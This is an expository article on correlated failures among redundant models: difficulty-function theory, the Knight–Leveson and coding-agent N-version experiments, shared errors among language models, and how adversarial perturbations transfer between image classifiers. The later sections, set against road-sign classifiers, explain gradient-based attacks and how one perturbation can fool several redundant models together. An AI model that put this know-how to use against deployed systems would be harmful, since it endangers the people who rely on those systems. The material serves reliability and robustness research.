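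P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, the covariance is negative and the two models fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose that 1% of signs have snow on them and another 1% have low sun behind them. Method A trains models on many photographs with low sun but few with snow, and method B does the reverse. Models from A fail with probability 0.8 on snowy signs and 0.01 on all others. Models from B fail with probability 0.8 on signs with low sun and 0.01 on all others. Each model fails on 1.79% of signs, as before. Two models from method A fail together with probability 0.0065, while one model from each method fail together with probability 0.00026, which is below the 0.00032 expected if their failures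 were independent.

The benefit still depends on the weather. In a month when half the signs have snow on them and none have low sun behind them, the mixed pair fails together on 0.4% of signs, about sixteen times as often as before. Two models from method A would fail together on 32%.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. But using two different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. On average, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the worse of the two unmixed pairs, AA and BB. It may fail together more often than the better one, so a developer who adds a much weaker method just for diversity can get more joint failures than by using the better method twice.

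*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes between forcing developers to work differently and tailoring the differences to known weaknesses. Hardware designers can tailor redundant parts by choosing some that are most reliable when cold and others that are most reliable when hot. The snow and low-sun classifiers are tailored in the same way. Tailoring requires knowing in advance which inputs cause trouble, and the paper reports that software developers rarely attempt it.

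A majority vote among different models can be wrong more often than a vote among identical copies. For example, there might be three equally common kinds of hard sign, with snow, low sun or dirt. Models from the first method always fail on snow and low sun, those from the second on low sun and dirt, and those from the third on dirt and snow. Each model is wrong on two-thirds of the hard signs, and so is a vote among three identical copies. A vote among three models, one from each method, is wrong on all of the hard signs, because two of the three models fail on each kind. Littlewood and colleagues warn that such cases exist, so a result for two models, where one correct output is enough, doesn't automatically apply to a majority vote.

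### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The averages above are useful to someone who must decide how to build a system. A car on the road contains particular models, however, and whether a given photograph defeats them is already settled. Let A(x) be 1 if the first model fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't, and define B(x) in the same way for the second. Then

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) A(x) B(x).

Only inputs on which both models fail add to the sum. Two programs drawn at random from the four-program population fail together with probability 0.0037, but a particular pair can be far from this average. Programs 2 and 3 fail together with probability 0.0085 because they have the same faults, while programs 1 and 4 never fail together. A developer who knew only the average could not tell how often the pair in their system would fail together.

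Q describes the inputs the car meets when nobody interferes with them, but an attacker can replace Q. If the attacker can find and present an input on which both models fail, Q(x) becomes 1 for that input and so does the probability of joint failure. If no input makes both models fail, the probability is 0. The average covariance does not affect the result. An attacker who always sends input 4 makes programs 2 and 3 fail together every time, even though input 4 accounts for fewer than one in 200 inputs in ordinary use. The attacker can make program 1 or program 4 fail alone, but cannot make both fail together.

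The snow and low-sun classifiers have a similar weakness. Suppose that one photograph in a million shows a snowy sign with low sun behind it, and that a model from either method misreads such a sign with probability 0.8. These photographs add less than one in a million to the average rate of joint failure, so any test on ordinary photographs would miss the effect, and the covariance would stay negative. An attacker who can arrange for both snow and glare raises the probability of joint failure to 0.64, even without knowing which models are in the car. An attacker who can also test photographs on those models can keep only the ones that both models misread.

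Attackers can also exploit easy inputs, because there are so many of them. If θ is 0.01, two models both fail on one easy photograph in ten thousand. A million different easy photographs would then include, on average, a hundred on which both models fail and one on which three models all fail. Adding models soon makes joint failure rare on easy inputs, but it helps much less on hard ones. If θ is 0.8, ten models still all fail on about one hard photograph in nine, on average, since 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107.

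Probability is still useful against attackers. Littlewood and Strigini argue that "deliberate", like "systematic", describes how a failure comes about, and that a system's owner is still uncertain about when the next new kind of attack will succeed. Once intruders discover a security hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, so the rate of attacks before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. If somebody published a sticker design that worked against a common set of classifiers, its share of the input distribution could rise in much the same way.

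An attacker who can defeat one copy of a system can defeat an identical copy too. For different models, it depends on whether the sets of inputs that defeat them overlap, and some engineers try to prevent the overlap by design. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run automatically altered variants of a program on the same inputs and watch for differences in behaviour. They build the variants so that no input can exploit more than one, which stops an attacker who has to compromise every variant with the same input. Designers can do this for classes of attack that they understand. They can't check in the same way that two trained classifiers share no errors, because nobody can list all the photographs that a classifier gets wrong.

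### Where trained models depart from the theory

Eckhardt and Lee's model applies only if knowing one version reveals nothing about the next. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that most such models make very restrictive assumptions and suit versions that teams develop in rigorous isolation. AI models are rarely developed that way, since many share training data or an underlying model.

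The consequences can be serious even if the models are trained separately. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) studies programs that start out independent and are then debugged with the same tests. After debugging, they no longer fail independently, even on a single known input. Suppose every program has a fault that makes it fail on some input, and a test set has an even chance of exposing that fault so that developers remove it. If each program has a separate test set, two programs both fail on that input with probability 0.25. If they share a test set, the probability is 0.5. In general, the probability that two programs with a shared test set both fail on an input is the square of the input's difficulty plus the variance, across possible test sets, in a program's chance of still failing on it.

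Shared training data probably has a similar effect, although Popov and Littlewood did not study it. If a large collection of photographs contains no snowy signs, every classifier that learns from it will have the same gap. The formula E[θ]² + Var(θ) would then underestimate the rate of joint failure for models from one population. But sharing can also help. Popov and Littlewood note that if tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, it can be better to run all of them on every program, because this removes more faults from each one. Two classifiers that both learn from a larger shared collection might likewise become more alike and still fail together less often.

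The theory also treats successive inputs as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a car in a snowstorm meets one snowy sign after another. The car's long-run rate of joint failure may match the formula's prediction, but the failures will be concentrated in a few journeys.

Even where the assumptions hold, θ is hard to measure. To estimate it for one input, a tester needs many independently developed versions and the correct answer. Littlewood points out that hardware engineers can usually observe many components in a few environments, whereas software engineers have a vast number of inputs but only the two or three versions that will go into the system. Training is easier to repeat than programming, so a laboratory could estimate θ for its own procedure by running it many times, but the estimate would not show how difficult the same photographs are for another company's models.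 Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004) worked on measuring θ for programs in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, and Bishop and Strigini look for worst-case estimates when only part of the function is known in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*. For systems where one channel contains software and the other only hardware, *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives a cautious upper limit on joint failure without measuring θ for the software, using the software's overall failure rate and the variation in difficulty for the hardware.

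Testers can also divide the inputs into broad classes and measure each version's failure rate in every class, as Littlewood and colleagues suggest. They then multiply the two versions' rates within each class and average the products, weighting each class by how common it is. If classifiers A and B each fail on 1% of clear signs and 80% of snowy ones, and 1% of signs are snowy, the estimated rate of joint failure is 0.0065, whereas multiplying their overall error rates gives 0.00032. The signs within a class still differ in difficulty, so the true rate is usually higher still. Littlewood and colleagues therefore recommend the figure as a claim limit, meaning that a regulator should not accept a claim that two versions fail together less often than this. To measure the actual rate, testers have to run both versions on the same inputs and count the joint failures.

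## How often separately built systems make the same mistakes

Researchers have counted joint failures among separately written programs since the 1980s, and more recently among language models. The results are easy to misread because there are several measures of joint error, and each needs its own baseline.

### Measures of joint error

Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, label the same 1,000 photographs, each of which shows one of four kinds of road sign.

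| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| A wrong | 110 | 90 |

System A is wrong on 200 photographs and System B on 150. They give the same wrong label on 63 of the 90 photographs that both get wrong.

The joint-failure rate is the share of all inputs on which both models fail, 9% here. If the models failed independently, it would be the product of their error rates, 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%.

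The conditional failure rate is one model's failure rate on the inputs the other gets wrong. B is wrong on 90 of the 200 photographs A gets wrong, or 45%, compared with a baseline of 15% on all photographs. A is wrong on 60% of the photographs B gets wrong, compared with a baseline of 20%.

Both models fail on 90 photographs and give the same wrong answer on 63 of them, so their agreement on wrong answers is 70%. Models choosing at random among the three possible wrong labels for each photograph would agree a third of the time.

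Accuracy can distort these comparisons. Two models that are each 95% accurate give the same answer on at least 90% of inputs, even if they never fail on the same one, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. The joint-failure rate can also fall while the models' errors overlap more. If A improved to 60 errors on 1,000 inputs and B to 50, with 40 in common, the joint-failure rate would fall from 9% to 4%, but B's failure rate when A fails would rise from 45% to 67%.

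Differences in difficulty alone can raise the joint-failure rate above the product of the error rates, as the difficulty function shows. Some wrong answers are also more common than others, which makes classifiers more likely to agree when they are wrong. If 80% of the classifiers that misread a certain sign call it "no entry" and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong labels, two of them picked at random agree 66% of the time. An excess over the simple baselines therefore shows that redundancy will help less than it would if errors were independent, but it doesn't identify the cause.

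### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Early analyses of N-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a missile-defence task. Each program takes up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

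Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results each program produced per input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure, even if the launch decision was right.

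In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

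Some pairs overlapped far more than this average suggests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure. But program 20, which failed on only 0.09% of all inputs, failed on every input where program 8 did. Program 8 failed on only about a third of the inputs where program 20 did.

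About half of the faults the tests revealed involved more than one program. When three points lie on a straight line, the chosen corner point can be between the other two or at one end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. But a shared mistake doesn't always cause many joint failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result at limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs.

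Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times.

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two people who proposed N-version programming, and his former students. They called the development process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also contrasted the result with their own six-program experiment, in which identical faults were rare. Finally, they objected to counting a vote as failed when most programs give wrong but different answers, because no wrong answer then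 wins the vote.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics' longer specification had prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. They argued that counting identical faults can't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics', tested independence and also rejected it. Voting among three programs in that experiment reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

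The definition of a failed vote depends on whether the system has a fallback, as the car does when it slows down. The Airbus A310's flap controls used two programs and disconnected if the programs' outputs differed too much, because the crew could fly and land safely with backup procedures. The critics' point about scale has some merit, since the programs in the experiment had at most about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on this task.

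### Programs written by AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

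| | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

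Joint failures were ten times as common in 1986, and 3.7 times as common in 2026, as they would be if programs failed independently. Comparing these ratios is misleading because the worst 2026 program failed so often that it accounts for about three-quarters of the predicted joint failures. The measure also counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 joint failures against a prediction of 2.7. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, often despite different languages and agent systems.

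Most of this overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be much larger than necessary, and the program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles, so those programs' results differed from the reference program's without clearly being wrong.

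Voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of about three on average. Much of that gain came from outvoting the worst program, which produced more than half of all individual failures. The other 47 programs failed 173 times on average, not far above the average of 131 for a three-program vote. Nearly every trio that failed did so on 419 inputs, as expected if two of its programs shared the circle mistake. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so picking a good program would have worked better here than voting among average ones.

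A single task can't show how general the overlap is, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 programming-contest problems, twelve mostly small or older models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. It discards programs that fail basic tests and compares the rest in pairs. If failures were independent, two programs that fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of a problem's T tests would share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. For example, programs that fail four and five of 20 tests would share one. Each pair's score is the observed number of shared failures minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance.

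This baseline accounts for how many tests each program fails, but it treats every test as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues partly correct for this by separating ordinary tests from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average score, which would be zero if programs failed independently, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. This gap probably overstates the real difference, because the score also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Even on ordinary tests, the failures of about two-thirds of the program pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts.

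Nogueira and colleagues also calculated that voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains over a single program were 43% and 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. No combination did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS.

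Among about 650 faulty programs examined by hand, different patterns of failure often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can also check whether models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, their answers would have matched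 13% and 33% of the time.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm, after controlling for accuracy and the other recorded features. A shared base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could identify only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, the predicted agreement between two models from different companies is 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, it rises only from about 40% to 45%.

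Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers if test writers include a tempting wrong option, as they usually try to. Tempting options may also partly explain why more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. A weak model makes many errors that are close to guesses, while a strong model's few errors may fall mostly on questions with one very plausible wrong answer. An incorrect answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would all be marked wrong for choosing the same correct option.

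Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, the measure Goel's team used adjusts for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs fail the same tests, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Strong models could fail together less often but still agree on the wrong answer more often when both fail.

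*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a baseline that allows for tempting wrong options. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. The road-sign table illustrates the calculation. At least one classifier is wrong on 260 photographs, and both give the same wrong label on 63 of these, or 24%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9.4% of the photographs that at least one gets wrong (0.03 ÷ 0.32). If wrong labels from other classifiers match half the time, the chance level is half of that, or 4.7%. The corrected measure, κ, is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (0.242 − 0.047) ÷ (1 − 0.047), or about 0.2. Because the calculation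 uses each model's overall error rate, κ still includes the effect of some questions being harder than others.

Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which pairs of models have a low κ without using the benchmark answers. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file compressor could compress two models' replies together. Replies that compress well together have patterns in common, even if their meanings differ. Pairs with less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but the relationship was weak (average rank correlation −0.216). Average κ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, so even those pairs shared more errors than chance predicts.

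*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared mistakes affect voting. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but there is no chance baseline to compare this figure with.

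In the study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, so voting would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best. Their conclusion that majority voting does not help is true only in comparison with the best models. The average model was right on about 75% of the questions. If fifteen models with that accuracy had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not show which one.

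Manrique and colleagues also report that models of similar ability resemble each other more than models from the same company do. Their similarity measure counts questions that both models answer correctly, so two accurate models score as similar almost automatically. Their finding is therefore weaker evidence about shared errors than Kim and colleagues' comparison of wrong answers.

### Errors in forecasts

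In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some added noise.

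Every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, so errors can be correlated even when forecasts are independent, and zero is not a fair baseline. Suppose that half the outcomes are yes and two forecasters choose their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both are too low whenever the answer is yes and too high whenever it is no, and their errors have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself show that models reason alike. Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. This is more direct evidence of a shared bias, which averaging the three forecasts would not remove.

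### Why the errors coincide

Difficulty alone could produce much of this overlap. The 27 students did not share training data as language models do, but they still failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Some of the hardest questions on Colombian law referred to documents that the models had not received or to rulings after their training, so even very diverse models would not have helped much without access to those sources.

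The difficulty of the questions doesn't easily explain why models with the same developer or architecture agree more, since a hard question is hard for models from different companies too. The extra agreement between related models in Kim and colleagues' data and the smaller benefit of voting when all the programs come from one model both suggest that shared training data or methods are a cause. But models from one company often share both, and none of these studies varied one while keeping the other fixed.

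Spiro suggests three reasons why models from different companies make similar forecasts: they learn from overlapping internet text, they receive similar training on human feedback, and they share the transformer architecture. Some indirect evidence supports the first. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus were too optimistic about roughly the same topics as the models (correlation 0.87), which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

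Models could also share errors because they memorised the same public solutions. Nogueira and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause in their study, partly because memorised solutions would usually be correct and so wouldn't appear among the failures. But models could still have learned the same unsuitable method from the same explanations. This could explain the circle mistake, though models may also have made it because the circle through three points is the more familiar calculation.

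### What a fixed test leaves out

These results all depend on the distribution of inputs tested. Knight and Leveson generated inputs to match what Boeing engineers considered realistic use. Programs 8 and 20 failed together on only 323 of a million such inputs, but an attacker or a change in the radar's surroundings could make those inputs much more common. The 27 AI-written programs that never failed in a million tests could still share a fault that only a different kind of input would expose.

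A fixed test can't change its inputs in response to a model's answers, the way an attacker can. To find out whether an attacker could defeat two models at once, testers have to search for inputs that defeat both. To test the models in a new environment, they have to collect inputs there.

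## Why an input altered to fool one model can fool others

An attacker who can't inspect a car's classifiers can train a similar one, alter a photograph until that classifier gets it wrong, and hope that the altered photograph also fools the car's classifiers. An alteration that works on models the attacker has never seen may work on several of them at once, so a single input could defeat all the models meant to back one another up.

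### How a small alteration changes the label

During training, a program repeatedly calculates the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. It finds the adjustments from the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes as each parameter changes. Attackers can turn this calculation around. They keep the parameters fixed, calculate how the loss changes with each pixel of the picture, and move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

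x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and J is the loss. ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, "sign" keeps only the plus or minus for each pixel, and ε is how much each pixel changes. The difference between x* and x is the adversarial perturbation. This formula changes the picture in a single step. Later methods, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and keep the total change to any pixel within ε.

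Experiments often set ε to 8 or 16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which is 3% or 6% of the range. Such a small change can have a large effect because it shifts every pixel in a direction that raises the loss. A modest-sized colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers, and if each change raises the loss by 0.00001, together they raise it by 1.5. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the label because its effects on the loss mostly cancel out.

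### What counts as transfer

The attacker calculates the perturbation on a source model and tries it on a victim model. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 45", and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Many papers call the victim the "target", which is easy to confuse with a targeted attack.

When classifiers vote, an untargeted perturbation may give them different wrong labels, and the car can detect the disagreement. A targeted perturbation that transfers gives them the same wrong label, which wins the vote. If the task has only two labels, classifiers that are wrong about an input all give it the same label, so untargeted transfer is enough to produce a wrong majority.

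Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to adversarial examples in 2014. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), they also found that examples made with one neural network could fool another trained on different data. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues then showed that examples could transfer between models trained with different machine learning techniques, which *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) calls cross-technique transfer. Yanpei Liu and colleagues tested larger models and found that untargeted examples transferred much more readily than targeted ones. To make targeted examples transfer, they calculated each perturbation on several source models at once.

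Different ways of calculating a transfer rate can give quite different results. Suppose a tester uses one model, the source, to alter 1,000 photographs, then tests them on another model, the victim. The victim misread 100 of the photographs before the alteration and misreads 370 afterwards, including 90 of the original 100, so the alteration caused 280 new errors. On 600 of the photographs, both models were right before the alteration and the source was wrong after it. The alteration also fooled the victim on 240 of those 600.

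| What the tester counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| All altered photographs that the victim misreads | 370 of 1,000, or 37% |
| New errors, among photographs that the victim first read correctly | 280 of 900, or 31% |
| New errors, among photographs that both models first read correctly and the source then misread | 240 of 600, or 40% |

The first rate also counts the victim's ordinary errors, so a victim that misclassifies half of all unaltered photographs would seem highly vulnerable even if the alteration did nothing. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses the second rate to avoid this. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the third, which also leaves out photographs on which the attack failed to fool the source model.

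The joint-failure rate is different because it is a share of all 1,000 photographs. Here it is at least 24%. Neither transfer rates for separate victims nor ordinary error rates show how often the victims fail together.

### A simplified calculation

Two simple models can illustrate what transfer depends on. Suppose each one classifies photographs by whether they show a stop sign. It multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "stop sign" if the total, called the score, is positive. The weights form a vector w, which points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Suppose also that both weight vectors have length 1 and that both models give a certain photograph of a stop sign a score of 1. To fool either model, an attacker has to lower its score by at least 1.

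The most efficient attack on the first model moves the photograph in the direction opposite to that model's weight vector. A perturbation of length 2 in that direction lowers the first model's score by 2, from 1 to −1, which changes its answer. The second model's score falls by 2 times the cosine of the angle between the two models' weight vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

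| Cosine between the weights | Fall in the second model's score | New score | Does the second model fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| −0.3 | −0.6 (a rise) | 1.6 | No |

With a cosine of 0.3, this perturbation does not fool the second model, but it would if it were longer than 3.33, because 3.33 × 0.3 is about 1. An attacker who can make larger changes can therefore succeed with a poorly matched source model.

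When two models have perpendicular weights, an attack on one has no effect on the other, but an attacker who knows both models can fool both by combining the two attacks. Moving the photograph by a distance c against each set of weights lowers both scores by c, and by Pythagoras's theorem the combined perturbation has length c√2. Both answers change when c is above 1, so a perturbation slightly longer than 1.41 is enough. This is shorter than the perturbation of length 2 in the table, which was longer than necessary to fool the first model alone.

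The same reasoning applies to k models whose weight vectors are mutually perpendicular. Moving the input by c against each vector lowers every score by c and has a total length of c√k, so one perturbation slightly longer than √k defeats all k models. No perturbation of length √k or less can do so, because each score has to fall by more than 1 and the squares of these falls add up to more than k. Defeating nine models with unrelated weaknesses therefore takes a perturbation only three times as long as defeating one, and defeating a hundred takes one ten times as long.

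The size of the change needed to fool several models at once also depends on how the attacker is limited. The √k result applies to the perturbation's overall length. With a per-pixel limit, as in the formula with ε, a joint attack can require an even smaller increase. Suppose one model uses only the left half of the photograph and another only the right half. Their weights are perpendicular, but the attacker can alter both halves at once without changing any pixel by more than an attack on one model would require.

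Real classifiers are not linear, so the direction that raises the loss fastest varies from picture to picture. The attacker also needs to know each model's weights or have a source model that resembles it closely enough. Still, transfer between separately trained models seems surprising, because two randomly chosen directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of typically about 0.003. If models had unrelated weaknesses, a perturbation made with one would hardly affect another.

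### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

One explanation is that models learn the same features, which are measurable properties of a picture that help to predict its label. Pointed ears help to predict "cat", and so might a faint pattern in the fur that no person would notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) divides useful features into robust and non-robust ones, for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over pictures x is positive, so that f(x) tends to be high for y = +1 and low for y = −1. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs every picture to make y · f(x) as low as possible, and non-robust otherwise.

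Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. If the data contain non-robust features, separately trained classifiers will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature will mislead them all.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain predictive features. They perturbed each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a standard classifier gave it a wrong label, then replaced the correct label with that label. A picture that people see as a dog might now be labelled "cat" and contain faint patterns that the classifier associates with cats. The researchers trained a new classifier on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after training on the original collection.

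The perturbations might also have slightly strengthened the visible features of the new class, and Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment is less open to this objection because the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A classifier that relied on visible features would then learn to call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new classifier was right on 43.7% of ordinary pictures, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

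Ilyas and colleagues tested whether shared features could explain transfer by training five network designs on mislabelled pictures made with one source model. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the source's adversarial examples fooled most often. This is only a correlation across five designs, but it is what we would expect if the models shared features. Preetum Nakkiran's results also fit this explanation. He constructed perturbations that did not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn anything useful from them. His perturbations also show that adversarial examples can exist without shared features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that their account may not cover every case. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and largely extended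 the findings.

This explanation implies that redundancy can fail even when models are developed separately. Two companies could collect their own photographs of road signs and share neither data nor code, and their classifiers could still learn the same fragile patterns, because the patterns come from the signs and the cameras. Reliability engineers call a shared condition that makes components fail together a coupling factor, and here it would be the task itself.

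### Overlapping directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured how wide a range of perturbations can fool two models at once. They trained two fully connected networks, a simple type of neural network, to read handwritten digits. For each digit, they searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled the first network. They found 44 on average, of which 25 also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

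Two convolutional networks, the type more common for images, shared much less. On average, only 15 perpendicular perturbations fooled the first network, and about two of those also fooled the second. Random mixtures fooled the first 80% of the time and the second 63%. A whole region of altered pictures therefore works against both models, so an attacker doesn't have to find one exact perturbation.

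Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the models' decision boundaries lying close together. A decision boundary is where a model's label changes from one class to another. For most pairs of models, they found that the two boundaries were closer to each other than a digit was to either one. With two neural networks, the attacker had to move a digit by 1.64 on average to cross the first boundary, and the second boundary was 0.32 beyond it. A perturbation about a fifth longer than needed to cross the first boundary would therefore usually cross both.

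Tramèr and colleagues also looked for a case where transfer fails. They trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. More than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every picture so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel alone helps distinguish the digits, so the linear classifier did not use them, while the quadratic classifier could multiply them and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

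After training on these pictures, each classifier was still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other. The attacker had to add the two perturbations to fool both, as in the calculation with perpendicular weights. So two models can be accurate and vulnerable without having the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues built this clue into the data deliberately, and they leave open whether any real dataset has a similar one.

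### Gradient alignment and model complexity

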